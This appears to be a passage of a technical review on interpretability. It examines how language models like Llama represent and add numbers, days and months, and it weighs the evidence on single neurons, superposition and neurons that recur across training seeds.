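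Fu and colleagues found number embeddings with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the newer and larger models Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and in several models that are not transformers. This extends the finding about representations, but it does not show whether these models combine the waves in the same way. Even in GPT-J, the step that turns two numbers into their sum is still the least understood part of the mechanism.

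## Does a circle in a large model's representations show how it computes?

Calendar questions are closer to the toy models' task than ordinary sums are, because their answers wrap round. Five days after Thursday is Tuesday, which is addition modulo 7, and six months after August is February, which is addition modulo 12. If the toy models are a good guide, a language model should arrange the days and the months each in a circle, and find the answer by moving round it.

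### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find circles in language models' representations. These autoencoders are networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. The researchers grouped similar directions and plotted the activations that each group accounted for. In GPT-2, separate groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months, with "winter" between December and January on the month circle.

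The researchers then gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. A model can therefore have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the two more capable models use their circles by intervening at the token that names the starting day or month. They moved the activation's position on the circle to a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt with that starting day.

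"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" concludes that circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in tasks such as adding a number of days to a day of the week. Its intervention, which changed the starting day's position on the circle, supports only the narrower claim that the model reads the starting day from the circle. A model that read "Thursday" from the circle, converted it to the number 4 and added in some other way would respond identically. To find out whether the model adds by rotating around the circle, researchers have to examine where it combines the starting day with the number of days to add.

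### Circles without arithmetic

Another reason for caution is that the circles also form in word embeddings such as word2vec, which do no arithmetic and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied these embeddings in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They found that, after adjusting for the overall frequency of each month's name, how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on the interval between them. For example, January and February occur together about as readily as June and July.

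A table with this property stays the same if every month is replaced by the next. Karkada and colleagues proved that word embeddings trained on a table like this vary as sines and cosines of the time of year. The reason is much the same as the one Wang and colleagues gave for the waves in toy models. In a toy model, the symmetry comes from the addition table that the network has to learn, but here it comes from how people write about months.

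The two explanations also predict different frequencies. For a toy model with a prime modulus, no frequency is better than another. For months in text, the strongest wave should be the one that completes one cycle per year, because months close together in the calendar occur together most often. That wave appears as a circle when researchers plot the months.

The circle of months remained even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence containing two month names, because many other words also vary with the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other groups and uses it to explain why embeddings of musical chords form the circle of fifths. Its theorem also implies that a group's matrices can appear in word embeddings simply because the data are symmetrical, so finding them there is not evidence that a network multiplies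 them.

### How Llama finds six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues looked for the calculation itself inside Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model addition questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, and ordinary sums of numbers up to 100. When the number to add was no more than one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions.

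Llama's mistakes count against the idea that it computes by rotation. On a circle, four months after November is no harder to find than four months after January. But Llama correctly answered all 66 month questions whose answer fell in the same calendar year as the starting month. Its accuracy across all 144 questions was 82%, so it got only about two thirds of the other 78 right, where the answer fell in the following year.

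Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to locate the calculation. This method looks for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries one piece of information, such as the starting month. The researchers run the model on "six months after October" and on "two months after April", then replace the second run's activation along the chosen directions with the first run's. If those directions carry the starting month and nothing else, the second run should output December, which is two months after October. Training adjusts the directions to make such swaps succeed as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researchers then measure how often the swaps succeed on new pairs of prompts.

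The search pointed to the feed-forward part of layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. Just before it, swapping eight directions changed the starting month as intended in 93% of tests, and swapping another eight changed the number of months to add in 97.5%. Just after it, swaps of the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, but swapping the final answer now worked in 85% of tests. The change happened at the same place for weekdays and hours. Probes did not reliably find a circle for the answer until about layers 22 to 25.

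These results show where the model combines its inputs, but not how. The search behind these results also had a lot of freedom to find directions that work. Moving information between tasks is a harder test, because the search fitted directions to each task separately.

The researchers first copied the relevant part of the activation from a sum such as "6+8=" into a question about months. If layer 18 contains an ordinary number, the later layers should turn the copied 14 into February, because 14 is two more than 12. The model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in each of the three calendar tasks, and for months it did so about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly.

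The study's best evidence that Llama adds first and wraps round later comes from copying activity in the other direction, from month questions into ordinary sums. On a circle of twelve, sums of 3 and 15 are the same point, March, so a representation on that circle could not distinguish them. After the copying, Llama gave different numbers for the two. Copying from "Six months after August" produced 14, and the intervention never made the model more likely to name a month.

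Copying from months to sums gave the predicted number, or a number exactly 100 too high, in just over 60% of cases. The waves involved all repeat every hundred, so they have the same values for 14 and 114. When Llama had answered the month question wrongly, copying from it still gave the correct sum (30 for twenty months after October, for example) in 63% of cases. In many of its mistakes, Llama had therefore added correctly and then failed to turn the sum into a month, which fits its difficulty with answers that fall in a later year.

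The evidence for weekdays is less consistent. January is naturally month 1, but people disagree about which day comes first, and Llama's numbering is hard to identify. The copying experiments worked best when Feucht and colleagues counted Monday as 5. A later experiment worked best when they counted Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They chose both numberings after seeing the results and say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

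### Twenty-eight neurons

If Llama converts months to numbers, it should add them with the same waves it uses for other numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums and found waves in *a* + *b* with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Using the same probes, they found base-ten circles in the calendar questions, even though the natural periods there are 7, 12 and 24.

They then changed the waves to match a different sum. Setting the sum to 6, for example, should make the model answer "June" to any month question. On average, the answers matching the new sum became much more likely, but the researchers had to make the waves ten times as strong as usual. The method also largely failed for some prompts, such as "three months after January". So the waves affect the answer, but other information in the model must too.

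The researchers next picked out the 28 neurons in layer 18 whose output weights overlapped most with the directions that carry the answer to an ordinary sum. These are about 0.2% of the neurons in the layer. The table gives the model's accuracy when they switched off these neurons, and when they switched off every other neuron in the layer instead. Calendar questions are limited to one full cycle. (The paper's figures for the intact model vary slightly between experiments.)

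| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 in that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sums | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |

The same few neurons matter in all four tasks, which is strong evidence for a shared mechanism. They don't perform the whole computation, because these tests leave the other layers intact. Most of the extra errors in the last column for ordinary sums came from adding two large numbers, so the set of 28 probably omits some neurons with long periods.

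These neurons fall into groups much like the frequency clusters in toy models. Each neuron's activity rises and falls with the sum at one of the six periods, and its output weights contribute to the wave with that period. Two neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers switched off only those two, the model gave more probability to the numbers or months on either side of the right answer.

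Some of the neurons may also carry out the multiplication that a Clock requires. Each neuron in Llama's feed-forward layers multiplies two weighted sums of its input, after passing one of them through a smooth variant of ReLU. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one factor that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. In one of these neurons, the first factor is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is high when the number to add is one more than a multiple of 5.

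The neuron therefore multiplies a periodic function of one input by a periodic function of the other, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. Such a neuron could be part of a Clock, but because it responds so selectively, it could also be an entry in an addition table for remainders after division by 5. In ordinary sums, both factors depended on both inputs in all 28 neurons, so the interpretation is less clear. In either case, the circle has five steps rather than twenty-four.

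Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how the later layers turn 14 into February. They studied one model and only questions that count forwards. Their results show that a model can represent the months in a circle without using that circle to add, but not how common this is.

### The circle near the output

The calendar circles do affect the answer in Llama's later layers. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with the one behind *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied the same model. They fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven possible answers at layer 28 of 32. When they moved an activation along the curve from Tuesday to Friday, the model's most probable answer changed to Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday. Moving it in a straight line made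 the probability jump between non-adjacent days.

However, the model has already done the addition by layer 28, so this experiment is compatible with base-ten addition at layer 18. The circle represents the starting day at one token and the answer at another, and the calculation in between uses different waves.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate points, even though the smooth changes might suggest that points between two days mean something, such as a time late on Tuesday. When they moved an activation round the circle at layer 2, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly in between. At layer 28 the changes were smoother, perhaps because so little computation remains before the output.

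Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the representation of Monday towards Sunday, and took this as a sign that the model represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3° for clock times, while neighbouring days were between 44° and 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute, while an equal move in another direction changed it by one to two hours.

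The model could still compute by rotation, since seven points are enough for addition modulo 7, and toy models also receive only whole numbers. But the result means that researchers can draw a smooth curve through a model's activations even when the model does not use the points between them. Weekdays may be a special case because there are only seven of them, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous quantities such as colour.

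### Spikes and remainders

The evidence for periodic features in numbers also needs careful interpretation. Researchers usually look for these features by applying a Fourier transform to a model's number embeddings and checking for spikes, which are periods at which the embeddings vary unusually strongly. Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined that had learned from ordinary text, including word embeddings. They also found them, with no network involved, in a count of how often each number occurs in the text, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

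A stricter test is whether a linear probe can recover a number's remainder after division from its embedding. Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of text and scored the probes with Cohen's kappa (*κ*), which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. For division by 10, where the remainder is the last digit, the probe on the transformer scored 85, which corresponds to identifying the digit correctly about 87% of the time. The probe on an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, scored close to 0, although the LSTM's waves at period 10 were stronger than the transformer's.

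Fu and colleagues prove a theorem that explains how this can happen. When numbers are sorted into ten groups by last digit, the total strength of the waves that repeat every ten numbers depends only on how far apart the groups' average embeddings are. If the averages are the same, there is no such wave, and no linear probe can predict the last digit better than guessing. But the groups can overlap even when their averages are far apart, because the members of each group may be widely scattered.

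The proof uses embeddings with one coordinate, which equals *A* times the last digit plus *B* times the number of complete tens. The table gives the positions of three numbers when *A* is 5.

| Number | Position if *B* = 0.03 | Position if *B* = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 35.12 | 275 |
| 57 | 35.15 | 335 |
| 48 | 40.12 | 280 |

With the small *B*, numbers ending in 7 cluster together, and a linear probe can identify every last digit. With the large *B*, the numbers from 0 to 999 lie in order, so the last digit changes at every step. A linear probe can only divide this line into ten stretches and assign one digit to each, so it gets at most 10.9% right. The group averages are still 5 apart, so the waves that repeat every ten numbers are just as strong.

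In the LSTM, too, the spread within each group hid the differences between groups. Adding residual connections, which give the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's, raised its score for remainders of 10 to 39. Architecture can therefore affect whether a representation carries over, even when the training data stay the same.

Fu and colleagues say that several studies, including those by Nanda and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, inferred modular structure from spikes. They are right that this inference is unreliable, but the Nanda and Zhou studies also removed waves and measured how much worse the model performed, which is evidence that spikes alone cannot provide. A successful probe is not enough either, because it shows only that the information is available. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and observe the effect, as Feucht and colleagues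 did.

### Where readable remainders come from

Fu and colleagues also altered the training text to see what makes remainders readable. When they replaced every number with a random one but kept the overall frequencies the same, the spikes remained but the probes did no better than chance. The transformer's score for remainders after division by 10 fell from 85 to 29 when they replaced the numbers with runs of numbers from other documents, and was 45 when the network had access to only one number at a time. The network therefore learns remainders partly from the words around a number and partly from the other numbers nearby.

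The spikes and the probe accuracy grew together smoothly during training on text, without the sudden jump seen in grokking. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the constant supply of varied text, which gives the network no fixed set of examples to memorise first. The phases that Nanda and colleagues found in their toy model may therefore depend on repeated training on the same small table.

Training on sums alone gave mixed results. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights with two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, and two seeds for each. With numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into groups of three, every run learned to add, and the probes read remainders of 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. With numbers of up to three digits, each a single token, the results varied:

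- Muon produced spikes at unrelated periods.
- AdamW grokked with one seed and never generalised with the other.
- The probes stayed close to chance in every run.

Each group in a long number is a sum modulo 1,000, but the three-digit sums never exceeded 999, so their data could not distinguish addition modulo 1,000 from addition modulo 1,111. This agrees with the toy models in one respect, since networks learned consistent circular features when the task required wrapping round. But two seeds per optimizer are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

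The number base also matters. When networks added six-digit numbers in base 15, probes could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, rather than modulo 2, 5 and 10 as in base 10. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary periods and the probes failed. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, because 10 and 15 are products of smaller numbers that share no common factor and 16 is not. That cannot be the whole explanation, because 113 is prime and Nanda and colleagues' network still learned waves for addition modulo 113. Networks in base 16 may also learn waves, but at frequencies that do not match the remainders the probes looked for.

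### What the toy models predicted

As expected from the toy models, Llama-3.1-8B uses periodic features to add, combines several periods to sharpen the answer, and has neurons that cluster by period. But the toy models were misleading about which circle it adds on. Someone who had seen the month circle and knew about the Clock algorithm would have expected a calculation modulo 12 and looked for it in the wrong directions.

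The networks' training could explain this difference. A toy model trained on addition modulo 12 has no other skill to reuse, so it has to learn the modular task directly. Llama's training data presumably contained many more sums of numbers than questions about months, and Llama could reuse the addition it had already learned. This suggests that a toy model's algorithm is least likely to carry over to a large model that can adapt a more general skill to the same task.

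Other language models may solve calendar questions differently. In Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the model that Feucht and colleagues studied, Fu and colleagues' probes could not recover remainders after division by 7 from the number embeddings. In DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, the probes scored 84. A model with recoverable remainders has at least some of what it would need to add weekdays modulo 7, but nobody has yet tested whether DeepSeek-V3 adds them this way.

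## What can be learned from single neurons?

Llama relies on 28 neurons for sums and calendar questions, which suggests a simple way to study any network by describing its neurons one at a time. Small modular-addition networks are a good test of this approach because their neurons are easy to describe. A neuron's frequency and its phase for each input are enough to predict its activity for every sum almost exactly. But one neuron's frequency and phases don't show how the network finds the answer, and the frequency usually changes with the random seed.

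### One strip of an area

Yip and colleagues worked out how neurons of the same frequency jointly produce an answer. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59 with constant attention, which leads to the Pizza algorithm. Constant attention treats the two inputs alike, so each neuron has the same phase *φ* for both, and its preactivation is proportional to cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + *φ*). The first factor is the same for every neuron of that frequency. The neuron's output weight for an answer *c* is roughly proportional to cos(*wc* + 2*φ*), as Gromov's phase rule predicts.

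Adding up the cluster's contributions to *c* is like estimating the area under a curve by cutting it into strips, a procedure called numerical integration. Each neuron supplies one strip. Its activity multiplied by its output wave gives the strip's height, and the overall size of its weights gives the width. With an unlimited number of neurons, the total would be an integral with a simple value:

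∫ ReLU(cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + *φ*)) cos(*wc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)

Here *φ* runs once round the circle, and area below the axis counts as negative. The result is a wave that peaks at the right answer. Multiplying it by the size of the shared factor, |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)|, gives the Pizza's formula.

A small cluster shows how little one neuron reveals. It has eight neurons at frequency 1, with phases 45° apart. For the sum 8 + 6 (mod 12), four of them are inactive. The table shows the other four, without the shared factor.

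| Phase | Activity | Answer the neuron favours most | Height for 1 | Height for 2 | Height for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.50 | 6 | −0.43 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 135° | 0.97 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 180° | 0.87 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 225° | 0.26 | 9 | −0.13 | −0.22 | −0.26 |
| Total | | | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Each strip is 0.785 wide (an eighth of 2π), so the areas are 0.53, 0.62 and 0.56. The exact integrals are 0.58, 0.67 and 0.58. The right answer, 2, gets the highest score even though no neuron favours it most, and the most active neuron favours 3.

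The main network that Yip and colleagues analysed used frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. At frequency 12 the phases were about 3° apart on average, which implies a little over a hundred neurons. Across all inputs, the neurons' total differed from the integral by 3 to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency.

They also wanted a guarantee that did not require running every input. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so within a strip the curve stays close to the strip's height. Adding up the largest possible deviations, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases, gives a limit on the error that holds for all inputs and answers. The limits came to between 48% and 70%, more than ten times the actual errors. They are loose because the error from a strip that is too wide often cancels the error from a neighbour that is too narrow, and the researchers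 had no quick way to account for this.

Even these figures cover only part of the calculation. ReLU(*x*) equals *x*/2 + |*x*|/2, and the limits apply only to the |*x*|/2 term, because the *x*/2 term contributes nothing to the integral. For the whole ReLU, the numbers in an appendix give limits of 131%, 88%, 95% and 81% for the four frequencies. A limit above 100% is useless, since assuming that the total was always zero would guarantee a smaller error. The small measured errors are therefore much better evidence for the integration account than the proofs are.

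### What the short description leaves out

In most neurons, a single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance in the preactivation, but Yip and colleagues found that the rest also matters. In about 84% of neurons, the second-strongest wave has twice the main frequency. The *x*/2 half of the ReLU passes this wave on, which adds a multiple of −cos *w*(*a*−*b*) cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*) to the logits. Zhong and colleagues' companion circles contribute the same term, which makes up for the Pizza's weakness on nearly opposite inputs. Here, the main circle's neurons carry the companion's wave as well as their own.

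As a result, the network's logits fit the Clock formula (*R*² = 0.98) better than the Pizza formula (0.86), although its attention cannot multiply anything. With only the absolute-value half of the ReLU, the Pizza formula fits better (0.99, against 0.85 for the Clock formula). Zhong and colleagues obtained their near-perfect Pizza fits after isolating one circle, which removes the companion. A researcher who rounded every neuron to its main frequency would therefore have predicted the wrong pattern of outputs for the intact network.

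### Sorting neurons before comparing them

Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on networks trained from 151 random seeds. Most networks had three to five key frequencies. Across all the networks, these frequencies were spread roughly evenly over the possible values, so a list of one network's neurons would be a poor guide to the neurons in another.

Networks may divide the same task among their neurons in incompatible ways, in which case descriptions of individual neurons would not transfer from one network to another. Comparing clusters of neurons instead may avoid this problem. Researchers can group neurons by frequency and then test whether each cluster carries out the same integration, whatever its frequency.

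By that standard, many of the 151 networks agree. In 100 of them, each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights, excluding neurons whose largest component was a constant. The measured errors were all below 10% in 82% of those networks' 358 clusters. But 24 of the 151 networks had at least ten neurons with mismatched frequencies.

When the modulus is prime, renumbering the inputs can turn one cluster of neurons into another, so neurons of different frequencies compute the same function up to that renumbering. With a modulus of 59, for example, a neuron of frequency 12 responds to 5*a* exactly as a neuron of frequency 1 responds to *a*, because 12 × 5 = 1 (mod 59).

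Both steps require knowing which property to sort by. For addition, that property comes from Fourier analysis, and for reorderings it comes from the matrices of the group. A neuron that responds to Texas has no frequency, and renaming places to turn it into a neuron for Ohio would make some facts of geography false.

### Superposition

The main objection to interpreting large models one neuron at a time is superposition. On this view, a language model has more features to represent than neurons, so it represents each feature as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many unrelated patterns.

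Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activity can be positive or negative, and has to represent three features. It could use the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in directions 120° apart. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each neuron's activity by the corresponding number in that feature's pattern and adding the results. If only the first feature is present, this gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zero. If the first two features are present together, each reads as 0.5, half its true strength. The scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

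Neither neuron in this example has a simple description, because each responds to more than one feature. The representation would work just as well if all three arrows were turned by the same angle. Superposition therefore implies that neurons will be hard to describe and that the mixture of features in each one may vary arbitrarily between training runs.

This view led many researchers to replace neurons with features learned by sparse autoencoders. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Toy addition networks are only weak evidence against that conclusion. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed had 512 neurons for only ten directions, more than enough to represent each direction with separate neurons.

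### Addition neurons in Llama

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits made of neurons must be larger than circuits made of learned features. They used Llama 3.1 8B and sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should prefer "have" to "has". They estimated how much each neuron or feature contributed to this preference, kept those with the highest estimates, and set the rest to their average activity.

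About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to reproduce the preference almost perfectly, which made neuron circuits as small as those built from a sparse autoencoder's features. Earlier comparisons were less favourable to neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to using a more accurate method of estimating contributions and to measuring each neuron's own activity rather than the feed-forward layer's output, which mixes the neurons together. The second change alone made circuits about a hundred times smaller.

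They then looked among Llama's neurons for the addition features that Anthropic's researchers had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the instruction-tuned version of Llama all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each neuron and each final digit, they calculated how often a sum with that final digit got a higher contribution from the neuron than a sum without it. Chance is 0.5, and a score near 0 or 1 means the neuron distinguishes the two groups well. For every final digit, at least one neuron scored above 0.9 or below 0.1. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 scored 0.999.

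A search through so many neurons is bound to turn up some good matches by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found activity related to human emotions, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of comparisons. Arora and colleagues ran a useful check by repeating their search for remainders after division by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, every neuron scored between 0.4 and 0.6. The only strong matches outside final digits were one neuron for odd and even sums and one for sums divisible by 5. These fit the periods of 2, 5 and 10 that other researchers found in language models.

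The researchers also found neurons for the tens digit, but these had noisier patterns and may track the sum's rough size. Together with the final-digit neurons, they match the exact and rough paths in Claude. This is evidence that similar roles recur in two models from different companies, but it is weaker evidence of how either model adds. All the final-digit neurons listed in the study are in layer 19 or later, whereas Feucht and colleagues located the addition in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, so many of these neurons probably help express a sum the model has already calculated.

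Arora and colleagues compared these roles with automatic descriptions, which another language model wrote from the texts that most strongly activated each neuron. Few descriptions mentioned the neuron's role in addition. The description of a neuron that tracks sums ending in 7 mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about US presidents. Another neuron tracks sums with a tens digit of 6, and its description mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president for most of the 1960s. Both neurons may appear related to history because producing a year can require the same digit as producing a sum.

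A second experiment compared the two models on the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons in Llama and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched the groups of features found in Claude. For five of the six groups, strengthening or weakening the neurons changed Llama's top answer. The researchers chose the neurons by hand and knew what they hoped to find, but the interventions show that most of the groups affect the answer in the expected way.

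### Does each neuron have one job?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata makes the broader claim that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to do several unrelated things. The essay treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity as separate "neuron poles", so a neuron with one job on each side counts as two clean poles. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

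Cammarata thinks that most of the apparent mixtures arise because a neuron comes to detect more things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A list of the texts that activate it would look arbitrary to anyone who had not seen these stages.

Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, also revisits an example from that paper. A feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, and the researchers interpreted this as a way to store more features than there were neurons. If so, later neurons should recover the car feature from that combination, but Cammarata now reports that none do. This undermines a famous example of superposition, though other networks could still use superposition.

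The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and applies mainly to strong activations. Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one function. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report more systematic tests from the same company. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some had several unrelated roles.

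The team then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether another model could use it. With the description, that model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage activated the neuron or was random text. This test is fairly easy, since the description "numbers" might well pass it for a neuron that tracks sums ending in 7, even though it misses what the neuron does in a sum. In a harder test, the team replaced the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, where 100% is the most that such a replacement could repair.

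Researchers at Anthropic studied neurons through their outputs. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activity, so it can respond to very different texts and still make one consistent contribution. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description, based on when it is active, does not mention John.

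Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Getting a model to state a fact wrongly usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. These results weaken the argument from superposition but don't refute it, because a feature can be spread over many neurons even if each neuron's contribution is readable.

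### How many neurons does a prediction need?

Goodfire's result about weak activations came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply posted under a pseudonym, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. The table shows results for the four model families that don't use mixture-of-experts.

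| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number of neurons rose in every family. Even if every neuron has a clear description, a full account of one prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model could involve hundreds of thousands of them. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because they were explaining a single choice between two verb forms. They also say that their fuller circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways of grouping them. In large models, the number of neurons is therefore another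 reason to sort them before comparing them, besides the toy-model problem.

inneratom-ai also questions how representative Goodfire's model is. It has one expert that handles every token, which Goodfire left untouched. Counting that expert, the share of active neurons kept is about 18% rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, part of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens before the neurons received them. The reply has not tested whether 90% of neuron poles have one main job, so it bears on how many neurons matter and leaves Cammarata's central claim open.

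Another worry is that a description may predict a neuron's activity on ordinary text but fail in situations outside the model's training data. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability was meant to help explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in such situations.

### The same description in another network

A neuron can be describable without its description holding in another network, as the frequencies in modular addition show. Goodfire's percentages measure only whether neurons are describable. In each of two models, 90% of neuron poles could have a single clear role, but the roles could be divided up quite differently. For example, the first model might have one neuron for all cars, while the second has separate neurons for sports cars and taxis.

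Chance may have less influence on which periods a model learns from language than from modular addition, because base-ten notation favours particular periods. This could explain why researchers found final-digit neurons in Llama after Anthropic had found similar features in Claude. Even so, the similarity is in their role, which researchers identified by searching, and a neuron's position in one model doesn't indicate where its counterpart might be in the other.

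When a model is fine-tuned, meaning trained further, a neuron's position remains a useful guide to its function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the originals. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had, and that the comparison helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. The original's neuron descriptions are therefore a reasonable starting point for the fine-tuned version. Models trained separately from random weights have no such shared history, so although some neurons recur between them, researchers have to match the neurons by what they do.

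## Do language models trained from different seeds learn the same mechanisms?

Matching neurons by what they do should be easiest when two models differ only in their seed. The seed usually determines a language model's starting weights and the order of its training text. A mechanism that doesn't recur across seeds is unlikely to recur in a model with a different architecture or different training data.

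Models trained from different seeds can be equally accurate and still behave differently. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released *PolyPythias*, a set of Pythia language models trained from ten seeds at each of five sizes. Only two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy for their size. But on multiple-choice science questions, agreement between seeds was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of this disagreement probably comes from guessing, since even the largest of these models has only 410 million weights.

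### Neurons that recur

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They recorded every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the most closely correlated neuron in each of the other four. A search this large will find some correlation by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing each layer's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged across the four other models, was more than 0.5.

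Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and was 4.16% in GPT2-small. Most of the universal neurons were easy to describe. For example, 18 of the 26 letters each had a neuron that responded to the letter and to words beginning with it.

Gurnee and colleagues took the low shares as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behaviour. The shares are weaker evidence that the models use different algorithms, since modular-addition networks that differ only in their frequencies would also share almost no neurons by this test. The correlations also did not capture a pattern found in all five seeds of GPT2-medium, where neurons that promote particular words became more common after the middle layers and neurons that suppress words became much more common at the very end.

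The share of neurons that count as universal depends on the cutoff. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found that 11.3% of GPT2-small's neurons were universal with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6. With the original cutoff of 0.5, the share rose from 4.7% to 5.7% during training, and over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint.

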